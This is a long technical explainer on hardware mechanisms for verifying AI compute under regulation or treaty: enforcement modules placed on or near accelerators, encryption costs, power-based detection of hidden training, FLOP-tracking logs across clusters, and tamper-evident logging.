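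Firmware on the GPU's existing cores has much of the same access and needs no new silicon. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on Nvidia's small cores appears to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. But outsiders can't easily confirm how firmware behaves on a proprietary chip, and the performance counters it would read were built for debugging. Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest approach and the weakest against an adversary. These counters could be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud providers.

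### A chiplet in the same package

Co-packaging keeps the module close to the accelerator without building it into someone else's die. An outside body could design the module, have it made at a different factory, and use the same die with several accelerators. Auditors could examine a small die with a published design. The accelerator's designer would still have to provide a connection for the module, and that connection would determine what the module can monitor. If the chip's external links run through the module, it can monitor and block them; otherwise, it has to rely on reports from the compute die, which may be false.

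#### Links between dies

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open industry standard for links between dies in a package. An enforcement module built to this standard could work with any accelerator that has a UCIe port. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) sets out security requirements that resemble those of an enforcement module. One die, the anchor, holds the main root of trust, which controls secure boot and attests to the other chiplets. Each other chiplet has a smaller "RoT-Lite" that manages local keys and applies policies loaded by the anchor. Secret keys must be encrypted when they pass between dies.

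The module should be the anchor, or at least have keys and rules that the compute die cannot change. If the main processor were the anchor, as it probably would be in an ordinary product, the module would take its policies from the chip it is supposed to check. The same applies to the "management director" in UCIe 2.0, the element that discovers and configures the other chiplets. The UCIe Consortium makes it the root of trust for managing the whole package.

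UCIe 3.0 added features that could help with the control line, including high-priority messages with predictable delays and fast signals for throttling or emergency shutdown (StorageNewsletter, 2025). The shutdown signal uses an open-drain connection, a shared wire that any attached device can pull to a low voltage. If a low voltage means "stop", as is usual with such wires, an attacker could block the module's shutdown signal by cutting the wire. The signal would be useful as a quick alarm, but the gate should still depend on a continuing, authenticated permission.

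The UCIe Consortium warns that opening the package exposes the connections between dies, even though the dies themselves stay covered. These connections usually run in the top metal layers, where an attacker can more easily insert something between the two ends. An attacker who knows their position can also disturb them more easily with electromagnetic pulses. A chiplet is therefore better protected than a chip elsewhere on the board but worse protected than a block on the compute die. The designer has to authenticate the chiplet's link to the compute die as if an attacker could reach it.

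#### Putting the module underneath

Designers could also build the module into the interposer under the dies. An active interposer contains transistors as well as wiring, so it can inspect what passes through it. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) proposed mounting untrusted commercial chiplets on a trusted active interposer, and developed the idea into a physical chip design using Arm components. Every message between chiplets has to cross the interposer, so its circuits can block forbidden messages without any change to the chiplets. This arrangement is called a 2.5D root of trust, after the industry's name for mounting dies side by side on an interposer.

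A follow-up paper, *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), extended the design to several processor cores with shared memory and explained why a separate security chiplet would be worse. All communication would have to detour through that chiplet, making it a bottleneck. The customer would also need trustworthy manufacturing for both the interposer and the chiplet, which might cancel the savings from using commercial parts. These are good objections to a chiplet that inspects all traffic inside the package, but they matter much less for one that checks licences and occasionally sends a permission.

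*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, 2026), a survey that shares the earlier paper's main title, describes two kinds of circuit for such an interposer. Transaction monitors enforce rules about which chiplet may use which memory addresses. Coherence checkers look for forgeries of the messages that processors exchange to keep their copies of shared data consistent. Both could stop a chiplet from reading another's secrets, but an enforcement module would need further circuits to count FLOP or recognise a training run. Those circuits would have to keep up with about 3 terabytes per second of traffic between an H100 and its HBM. The published designs are also meant to defend against dishonest chip suppliers rather than an owner who can take the package apart. An owner who obtains bare compute dies could try mounting them on an ordinary interposer.

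#### Pairing the dies

Cryptography can make those bare dies useless. One possible scheme, put together from features that existing roots of trust already have, works like this:

1. The factory tests the compute die and then locks its arithmetic.
2. After assembly, the module generates a private key internally and releases only the public key.
3. The compute die permanently records that public key in fuses, tiny links that the chip can set only once.
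4. At each start, the compute die sends the module a nonce and unlocks only if the signed reply matches the recorded key.
5. While the chip runs, the module keeps sending fresh signed permissions, and the compute die locks again when they stop.

Without the last step, an attacker could let the genuine module respond at start-up and then disconnect it. If every module has its own key, recording a different key in each compute die also prevents one genuine module from responding for thousands of accelerators.

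For gating, the compute die needs only the module's public key. A trustworthy log also requires a private key on the compute die, so that the module can check that the measurements it receives come from the right die. Someone who extracted that key could send the module forged measurements.

All this requires the accelerator's designer, whether Nvidia or another company, to put a lock on the compute die, but a chiplet can reduce the designer's part to a small, well-defined circuit. The best design for a future chip seems to be a simple lock on the compute die, which auditors can check thoroughly, with a larger programmable module beside it. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a pairing on an AI accelerator.

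#### Dies that never reach the packaging plant

If the module is on a separate die, somebody can divert compute dies before a packaging plant adds it. Petrie and Aarne note that this attack is harder when the module shares the accelerator's mask. Diverting 1 per cent of a million dies would yield 10,000, the smallest number that would interest the clandestine project in Petrie's threat model. Packaging plants also discard some dies as faulty, so the losses might look like scrap.

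Locking each compute die at the factory makes a stolen die useless unless the thief can unlock it. But the factory has to run the die's arithmetic to test it, and the test mode could become a way around the lock. Caliptra's threat model lists misuse of test and debugging functions as a route to a device's secrets. The safest arrangement would permanently disable the test mode before the die leaves the foundry, though this would make later faults harder to diagnose.

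The thief could also supply a fake module. For Graphcore's prototype, Vaswani and colleagues assumed that an attacker might control everything after the chip's design was complete. The root of trust therefore generated its secret inside the chip at the end of manufacturing, so nobody in the factory needed to handle it. The matching public key still has to reach the authority that certifies genuine devices. According to the Caliptra specification, an attacker in the supply chain could substitute a different key at this step if the chip relies on version 1.0 alone. Version 2.0 protects the certification request from alteration.

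A treaty body could adapt another Caliptra feature, which lets a buyer permanently add fresh random data to the device, in up to two slots of 16 bytes. The device then derives a new identity from this data. An attacker who copied the factory secret beforehand can't derive the new identity. Inspectors could add such data when modules arrive at a monitored packaging plant, though they would need to be sure they were dealing with the genuine device when they registered it.

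#### In the memory stack

Another option is to put a processor in the HBM stack, which sits in the same package. It could read weights and intermediate results directly, take snapshots for auditors, and recompute a random sample of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne like this position because HBM is difficult to manufacture, all leading accelerators use it, and its design is simpler and more transferable than that of most other components. If the few HBM makers cooperated, the module might therefore reach accelerators from many designers.

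That depends on memory makers adding suitable processors, which they want to do for efficiency, not for enforcement. An accelerator also uses several memory stacks, so a module in one can monitor only the data stored there unless the modules exchange data. Unlike accelerators that rely on HBM, Graphcore's GC200 computes from about 900 megabytes of memory on the die. If other accelerators did the same, a module in the memory stack could monitor less of their work.

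### On cards outside the package

The network card is the most promising place to put the module for accelerators that already exist, because it can observe traffic between servers. Amazon's Nitro system already uses such cards as a security boundary between customers who share a server. Amazon also puts its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, so replacing the standard card is feasible. However, large cloud companies use custom network protocols, which Petrie and Aarne think would be possible but costly to change. Nvidia would probably also have to change its confidential-computing mode, which blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly.

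A module on the network card could monitor and interrupt a training run across thousands of servers, but it would miss most of what happened in a job that fitted inside one NVL72 rack, because the rack's 72 GPUs communicate through NVLink and that traffic never reaches the card. The owner could also swap the card for an ordinary one. If the remaining cards encrypted their traffic, the altered server couldn't communicate with them, but an owner who replaced every card would have a working cluster without the module's controls. Enforcing a promise about future use therefore requires either an accelerator that works only with the right card or an enclosure that keeps the two together.

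The management card is even easier to replace, which makes the module easier to install but weakens enforcement. Many newer servers follow a standard for this card, the Datacenter Secure Control Module, and the NVL72 uses a card with the same electrical connections that is 10 per cent smaller. The card has little effect on the accelerator's speed, so a designer could add a module with relatively little disruption. But the card sits off the main data path, and an attacker may be able to feed it false readings, so a module there is best used to corroborate other records.

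### The interlock

Many of these weaknesses arise because the module monitors the accelerator from outside its data path. FlexHEG instead proposes an interlock, a module placed so that all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. The interlock can observe this traffic without relying on the accelerator's reports, and can stop the accelerator's work by withholding data. Its designer can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes the interlock easier to adapt to a new accelerator model. Petrie and Aarne suggest four places to build one: a block on the compute die, a nearby chiplet, the HBM, or a separate relay such as the network card.

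An interlock can monitor only the data that crosses the boundary. A chip that already has its program and data could keep computing for a while without any traffic. Training a frontier model requires constant exchanges between accelerators, so withholding data would halt a large run quickly, but a small job could continue for longer. A single accelerator's traffic may look like ordinary matrix multiplication, so the modules have to combine their observations to recognise what the cluster is doing.

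Speed is the main engineering difficulty. Ansari says the published literature has not addressed the overhead of passing all the chip's traffic through a guarantee processor, and points out that a single processor is a single point of failure. The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic, the faster it must handle data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its HBM, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the host and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne would ideally have the module read a buffer and control the encryption circuits, and leave the rest of the data handling to conventional hardware.

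#### What encryption would cost

The interlock has to encrypt data that leaves its protected area, or an attacker could read or change it on the way to the next accelerator. It also needs authentication, so that the receiving module can detect changes. AES-GCM, a standard method, does both. Petrie and Aarne count 14 rounds of encryption with about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of an H100's computing capacity is then

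share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic encrypted | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of H100 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 × 10⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 × 10⁹ | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| HBM | 3,000 × 10⁹ | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |

(Petrie and Aarne's own PCIe line prints 3,000 where it should have 128, but their answer of 0.5 per cent is correct.)

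These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the power and circuit area that encryption would need. They don't mean that a training run would slow down by 3 or 11 per cent, because separate circuits would do the encryption, and specialised ones might need less power and area. Delay should also be manageable. AES-GCM can prepare its encryption stream before the data arrives and then combine the two in one quick step. The authentication result follows separately. Each encryption needs a new nonce, because repeating one could let an attacker work out the secret key.

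Real hardware supports the PCIe estimate best. Graphcore's prototype encrypted its PCIe link at the full 32 gigabytes per second, and commercial network cards encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second. NVLink carries nine times as much data as those cards can encrypt, and HBM carries thirty times as much. If the module can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a pseudo-random sample of the traffic, which takes much less processing but doesn't keep the data secret.

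The estimates favour drawing the protected boundary around the whole package. If the enclosure keeps attackers away from the wires between the compute die and HBM, data on those wires could stay unencrypted, and only the external links would need protection. Encrypting both NVLink and PCIe would take about 4 per cent of the chip's capacity. If cost rises roughly in proportion, that is more than the 1 to 2 per cent Petrie and Aarne think developers would normally accept, but within the 5 per cent they consider tolerable under regulation. Encrypting the HBM as well would raise this to about 15 per cent, which only a project with high-level political support could justify.

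## Measuring the work an accelerator does

Wherever a designer puts the module, it needs evidence about the accelerator's work that the owner can't easily falsify. Petrie and Aarne consider five sources: memory contents, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power draw. Memory, instructions and traffic can reveal a job in detail, but an owner might feed the module false data. Power draw is much harder to fake but much harder to interpret. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer combining several independent sources, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently.

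### Five sources of evidence

A module that can read the weights in the accelerator's memory can check claims about the model's size and architecture. The owner might substitute false data on the way to the module, particularly if the module reads memory over PCIe, where the data passes through several other components. To detect this, the module can recompute a result from the inputs in memory, or compare the memory contents with the data leaving the accelerator. The owner would then have to fake weights, results and traffic that were consistent with each other.

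Instructions reach the accelerator as kernels, small programs for operations such as multiplying two matrices. A kernel shows exactly how much arithmetic the host requested. Multiplying a matrix of *M* rows and *K* columns by one of *K* rows and *N* columns takes about 2*MNK* operations, because each of the *MN* results needs *K* multiplications and about as many additions. This evidence is reliable only if the module receives every kernel and the accelerator runs each one as written. An owner could try to send some kernels by another route, and someone who replaced the chip's firmware could make it run different ones. Recomputing a sample of results would catch kernels that the chip ran wrongly. Unexplained power use might reveal kernels that never reached the module.

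Network traffic shows which accelerators are working together and how much data they exchange. An owner could disguise this pattern with dummy messages or bypass the module with an extra cable. If the modules at both ends authenticate the traffic, each can confirm where a message came from, and auditors can compare the sender's records with the receiver's. An interlock prevents the bypass because all data must pass through it.

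Performance counters come closest to counting FLOP directly, but software usually reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator who controls this software could invent the readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one runs. Detailed counters can also be slow to read. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a monitoring system whose profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a job's running time. That tool is for debugging, and a dedicated metering circuit should be far faster. A power sensor outside the chip can help expose false readings, for example when a GPU reports light work while drawing a heavy current.

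Power draw is the only source that a module can measure entirely from outside the accelerator. An owner can't forge the reading without physically interfering with the sensor or the supply, but can change the job so that its power draw looks harmless. The existing flexHEG prototype measures power this way, but neither its design nor its results appear to be public. Several other studies published in 2026 give a better idea of what such a device could do.

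### Estimating FLOP from power

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might seem to be a simple way to count FLOP. The difficulty is that some operations use far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each one uses, and *P*₀ is overhead such as leakage and cooling. The meter measures only *P*. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, they found that *r* ranged from 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. The same energy could therefore pay for 25 times as many operations in one case as in the other.

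An owner can exploit this even if the verifier knows how many operations the declared work needs and which number format it uses. Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. Honest work of this kind could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The owner runs it at the low end and uses the 1.09 picojoules saved for hidden 8-bit operations, which need as little as 0.51 picojoules each. That is enough for about 2.1 hidden operations for every declared one, or 90 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the overhead leaves room for another 26 per cent, for a total of 116 per cent. The A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden work just fits into the 58 per cent of the time that the declared work leaves free.

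This is a worst case, because it assumes the owner can minimise every kind of energy use at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also give a schedule that matches the expected energy and still hides work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's operating conditions and impose some further restrictions, the limit on hidden work falls to 5.9 per cent. A power sensor alone therefore measures FLOPs poorly, though it works well as a check on another meter.

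### Recognising training

If a rule forbids training and allows inference, the module may only need to tell the two apart. Inference runs only forward passes, which turn an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update mostly moves data through memory, so it often causes a brief dip in power draw.

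When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, classifiers had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Three studies have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer relative of the H100. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on an H200, but trained the detector only on permitted work.

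| Study | Measurements | Accuracy | Detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Once per second, on nine GPU types | 98.2% overall | 59–100% for new disguises; 43–87% for new ones designed with a copy of the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million per second, on one H200 | 97% on models new to the classifier | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
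| Kimpson | 200,000 per second, on one H200 | Wrongly flagged 0.6% of samples of permitted text generation | At least 99.9% for five disguises, none adapted to the detector |

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the simulated attacker had a copy of the classifier and switched tasks whenever the copy began to flag what it was running. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. Retraining helped a great deal, but the last round is the most relevant to an enforcement module, because publishing a treaty module's design would give every attacker a copy of the classifier. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping old records and re-examining them whenever the classifier improves. That could deter a covert adversary, who would have to worry about future classifiers too,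 but it wouldn't deter an overt one.

The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on hardware that stops an owner from altering the readings, replacing them on the way to the verifier, or swapping the monitoring software. An external probe avoids the first of these problems, but someone still has to protect the probe.

Diluted LoRA was the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so its updates are short. The diluted version mixes those updates with a lot of genuine inference. The extra rule in the table checks for the power dip that each update still causes. All four disguises slowed training, by between 28 and 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the full model. At the upper end, an attacker would need more than three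 times as many chips to finish in the same time. That might deter a company, but a state with spare accelerators could decide to use them.

Kimpson's approach fits a treaty that requires the owner to declare every job. The monitor learns the electrical pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 complete training episodes that Kimpson hid among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that many chips raise at once.

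The monitor's main weakness is that the owner controls the chip while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added training to just 5 per cent of the samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra false alarms that might have warned inspectors. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and then test the monitor with training jobs that closely resemble the permitted work.

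All of these experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. The two that used current probes each monitored a single GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight together. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, an encouraging result that they attribute partly to distinctive NVLink traffic. That explanation is less certain, because none of their nine readings measured NVLink directly.

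### Declaring each operation

Classifiers rely on general patterns and will always make some mistakes. Petrie and Aarne would direct the most ambitious research toward a more exact method, in which the developer declares every operation and the module checks the declarations. The declared operations and the data passing between them form a compute graph, which records how the job produced each piece of data. Common AI software such as PyTorch already builds such graphs.

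With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph before the job starts. The module can then block a forbidden job before it runs, but the method works only if the sequence of operations is fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the data determines which parts of the network process it, so the developer can't list the exact operations in advance.

A dynamic declaration instead records each operation as the accelerator performs it. This also avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can read every program and decide whether its behaviour will have a given property. The module has a record of what the program did, so it doesn't have to predict it. However, the module may detect a violation only after the accelerator has done some of the forbidden work.

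These records could become very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce 1 gigabyte of records per second. Ten kernels per second may be far too low. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, as Kimpson and colleagues did in some of their tests, would take an A100 about 55 microseconds at its published top speed, so the chip could run around 18,000 such kernels per second. Training repeats the same steps, so the records should compress well, but the modules would still have to divide the analysis among themselves.

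#### Recomputing a random sample

A declaration is only a claim, so the module needs a way to test it. If it trusts the accelerator to follow instructions, it can compare the declaration with the kernels. Otherwise, it can repeat some of the work itself:

1. The host or the accelerator declares an operation and says where its inputs and output are in memory.
2. Once the declaration is fixed, the module picks part of the output at random.
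3. The module reads that part and the inputs that should have produced it.
4. It repeats the calculation and compares the answers.

Spot-checking matrix multiplication can take very little computation. Recomputing one number in the product of two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes about 4,096 operations, compared with 17 billion for the whole product. The 500 checks that would almost certainly expose a job with 1 per cent false results would take about 2 million operations. Even a core as small as Darjeeling's could probably do that in about a second, if it could fetch the data fast enough. So a module needs the computing power of a streaming multiprocessor only if it has to check much more thoroughly.

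The timing is more difficult because accelerators run many operations at once, and one of them may overwrite the inputs before the module has read them. Making the accelerator wait would slow the job down. The answers may also differ slightly even when no one is cheating, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The module therefore has to allow small differences without letting a cheat hide larger ones.

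Random recomputation can show that an accelerator did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else. A chip could pass every check and still use spare capacity to run an undeclared job. Power measurements can bound that spare capacity, and the bound is much tighter when the verifier can rerun the declared work.

All this is still only a design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to create the language for describing workloads and the system for checking them, and another four to build tools that translate existing kernels into that language.

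### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Ordinary accounting makes it easy to understate the computation behind a model. A developer could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre was running inference when all of it was training one model, or present one long training run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a history of computation to the data itself. Each module keeps a log of the FLOP performed by every accelerator that could have influenced the data it now holds. The method works like this:

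1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The module creates a new session identity and sets the counter for that session to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the module raises this counter, using performance counters, kernels, power draw or some other measurement.
4. Before the accelerator sends data to another one, its module sends the entire log ahead of the data.
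5. The receiving module adds any sources missing from its own log. For a source already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The log needs a separate entry for each source because accelerators send results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single running total | With a count for each source |
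|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A records 2,000 | A records A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 FLOP | B records 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B records A: 2,000 and B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A records 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A records A: 2,000 and B: 1,000, a total of 3,000 |

The single total counts A's work twice. In real training, where accelerators exchange data constantly, the error would grow exponentially even if no accelerator did any new work. Keeping the higher count for each source is safe because counters only rise, so the higher count is the more recent one. If A had performed another 500 FLOP while waiting for B, its own entry would be 2,500, and the old count of 2,000 coming back from B would not replace it.

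Long transfers need a precaution because the accelerator could do more work after the log is sent and include the results at the end of the same transfer. Petrie and Aarne propose that the module add an allowance for this work to the log in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. The module would also hold back incoming data until the transfer finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't accumulate because the receiving module keeps the highest figure rather than adding successive figures.

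#### The size of the log

Each accelerator's entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to distinguish accelerators from outside data. A million entries therefore take about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. Twelve bytes can hold a number up to about 8 × 10²⁸, far more than one accelerator could reach. An eight-byte counter would be too small, because an H100 performing 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would overflow it in under three hours.

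Sending 30 megabytes through an 800-gigabit network card takes about 0.3 milliseconds. That adds little to a transfer of several gigabytes, the case Petrie and Aarne have in mind, but it would be a large overhead for an accelerator that sends many small messages. They suggest some modules could summarise the counts for a whole group.

When a finished model leaves the cluster, the module can sign a certificate containing the detailed log. If a developer later combines two models, a verifier can match the session identities in their logs to avoid counting shared work twice.

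The log counts all work that could have influenced the data, even work that had no effect, but it can also omit work that mattered. Suppose 100 accelerators each try to solve a problem and only the successful one sends its answer to be used for training. The log would omit the work of the other 99, although the developer needed all those attempts to get a good answer. The total can be no more accurate than the local counters. If those rely on power alone, they could miss a large share of the work before the modules exchange any logs.

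### Computation hidden in outside data

An owner could defeat the count by sending data out of the cluster and bringing it back in, which Petrie and Aarne call FLOP "laundering". For example, a developer could train a model almost to the legal limit, save its weights, restart the accelerators and load the weights as if they were ordinary training data, and the new log would start from zero.

The module hashes any data that enters from outside and records the hash and the amount of data in the log. An auditor can clear the data by inspecting it, perhaps by tracing the sources of random samples, and signing a statement that people produced the data with that hash. The module or a later verifier can then check that the hash in the statement matches the one in the log. This method would be awkward for training data generated by other AI systems, since that data would need its own computation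 history.

The other way is to impose a delay. The auditor only confirms having received the data's hash a certain time ago and doesn't need to examine the data. A public blockchain could serve the same purpose, since it shows when someone added the hash. Suppose the modules stop any job at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data has to be three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would have to split the work into ten runs and wait three months between runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total at 30 months or more. The nine waits come to 27 months, and the runs take additional time.

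A much shorter delay could stop an owner from secretly joining two clusters running at the same time, because accelerators training one model have to exchange data continuously. Petrie and Aarne think a few seconds might be enough. The interlock could impose this delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the data. An H100's PCIe link can carry 128 gigabytes per second, so each second of delay at full speed would require 128 gigabytes of memory. The designer would probably have to limit how fast outside data can enter.

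Some outside data, such as questions from a chatbot's users, can't be delayed. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts in without an explanation and keep a running total. The right allowance depends on what an owner might smuggle in. At 1 gigabyte a day, a terabyte of model weights would take nearly three years to bring in, but a small set of LoRA parameters could arrive in a day.

### What a correct count leaves out

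A FLOP count doesn't show what the computation was for. The same 10²⁵ operations could train a language model or simulate the climate. A classifier can narrow down the purpose, but it can't show that the run produced a useful model. Kimpson's monitor, for example, flagged both real training and a run that discarded every weight update.

The rule also has to define an operation. A simple counter weights an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. Accelerators may perform more operations than the training method requires, for instance by repeating a calculation to save memory. Kimpson and colleagues count the operations the hardware executes, while a legal threshold might refer to those the method requires. A developer near the threshold could therefore exceed it under only one of these definitions.

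Training computation is only a rough guide to capability, because developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. Ansari also notes that developers could get around a threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. FlexHEG's log would partly address this if both models stayed within the system, because the larger model's outputs would carry its computation history into the smaller model's log. Outputs bought from another company without such a history would count as outside data. Someone still has to test a model to find out what it can do. Petrie and Aarne hope that modules could eventually confirm that a developer ran those tests properly, but they leave such checks to future research.

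## Keeping a log that reveals tampering

A meter's readings are good evidence only if the accelerator's owner can't change them later. Ordinary logging services rely on the honesty of whoever runs them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, cites Amazon's CloudTrail, whose integrity checks are useful only to customers who trust Amazon. Trusting the operator is a mistake when it is a party to the dispute, as an accelerator's owner usually would be. Even the H100, a commercial accelerator, has no built-in sealed logging, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). The cryptography for tamper-evident logs is well established, though, and public logs of website certificates already use much of it.

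### Chaining the records

The module first turns each measurement into a record, which might contain a session number, the time, the hash of a kernel and the FLOP counted. It then links the records in a hash chain:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is a hash function and *h*ᵢ is the hash after record *i*. The first step uses a fixed value, such as a string of zeros, in place of a previous hash. Each hash depends on the record and on the previous hash, so the latest one is a fingerprint of the entire log. If the owner changes record 500 from "training" to "inference", *h*₅₀₀ and every hash after it change.

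The chain alone can't reveal tampering, because anyone can run the hash function. An owner could change record 500 and then recalculate all the later hashes. The latest hash therefore has to be kept where the owner can't alter it, either inside the module or with an auditor.

The module must also hash each record quickly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) explains that some operating-system loggers queue events and process them slightly later. An attacker who takes over the machine can change the queue in the meantime. An enforcement module can avoid this by hashing each measurement in its own protected memory before the host can access it.

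### Proofs short enough to send

To check one old record in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every record between it and the latest hash. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The module hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues pairing until one hash, the root, is left.

In a log of eight records, the owner can prove that record 4 is present by supplying it with three hashes: the hash of record 3, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 4, combines that hash with the other three in order, and checks that the result matches the root. This is called an inclusion proof. With *n* records it takes about log₂ *n* hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof.

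Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a prototype on a log of 80 million events. Their tree needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was present, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype signed a new statement after every event and added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. A module that signed once a minute would avoid most of the signing work.

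Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, uses essentially the same tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one byte to put before a record and a different one before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as a record. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. If the newer log has *n* records, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. An auditor who has last month's root can therefore check that nobody has rewritten last month's records, and doesn't have to download them again to do it.

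### Checkpoints, a counter and the time

At regular intervals the module signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's current state. It should contain:

- the module's identity and the current session number;
- the number of records and the Merkle root;
- the hash of the previous checkpoint;
- the value of a counter that only rises;
- the time.

The checkpoints thus form a hash chain of their own, while the tree provides short proofs about individual records.

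The counter guards against rollback. Suppose the owner copies the log and all the module's saved data on Monday, runs a forbidden job on Tuesday, and then restores Monday's copy. Every hash and signature would be valid, but a monotonic counter, a number in protected memory that nobody can lower, would still have Tuesday's value and reveal the switch. Such counters are available commercially. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on rollback in confidential cloud computing, cites one in Thales's hardware security modules, as well as research systems that provide counters as a network service.

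Protected memory can wear out if the module writes to it too often. Raising the counter for every record, at ten records a second, would take 315 million writes a year, while raising it once a minute would take about 526,000. With the slower schedule, however, a power cut could erase up to a minute of records. The module should therefore log every start-up, so that an owner who keeps cutting the power just before a checkpoint leaves an obvious pattern. It should also raise the counter before signing each checkpoint, because otherwise a badly timed power cut could lead it to sign two different checkpoints with the same number.

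An auditor can establish roughly when records were written without trusting the module's clock. If the auditor sends the module a nonce at noon and the module logs it, every record that follows it in the log must have been written after noon. If the auditor receives a checkpoint at one o'clock, every record it covers must have been written before one. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing a log's latest root somewhere public, such as a newspaper, which would let anyone check that the records it covers were written before publication.

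### Keys that change as the log grows

If the module used one private key for years, a thief who extracted it could sign a completely new history. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log that limits this damage by changing the key after every record:

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

The module authenticates record *j* with the secret key *A*ⱼ, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. An attacker who later takes over the machine gets the current key and can calculate future ones, but can't reverse the hash function to find earlier keys and so can't forge the old records. This property, called forward security, depends on the module erasing each key completely, and it fails if a copy is left in flash memory.

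The auditor in this design needs the first key, *A*₀, to check the log. Anyone with *A*₀ can calculate all the later keys, so the auditor could also forge records. That might be acceptable for a bank checking its own devices, but not for rival governments checking each other. A treaty module could instead create a new signature key pair every day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase that private key. Every government could then check the signatures without being able to forge them. The module's permanent identity key must not be usable to replace an old daily key, or a thief who stole it could rewrite the log from that day on.

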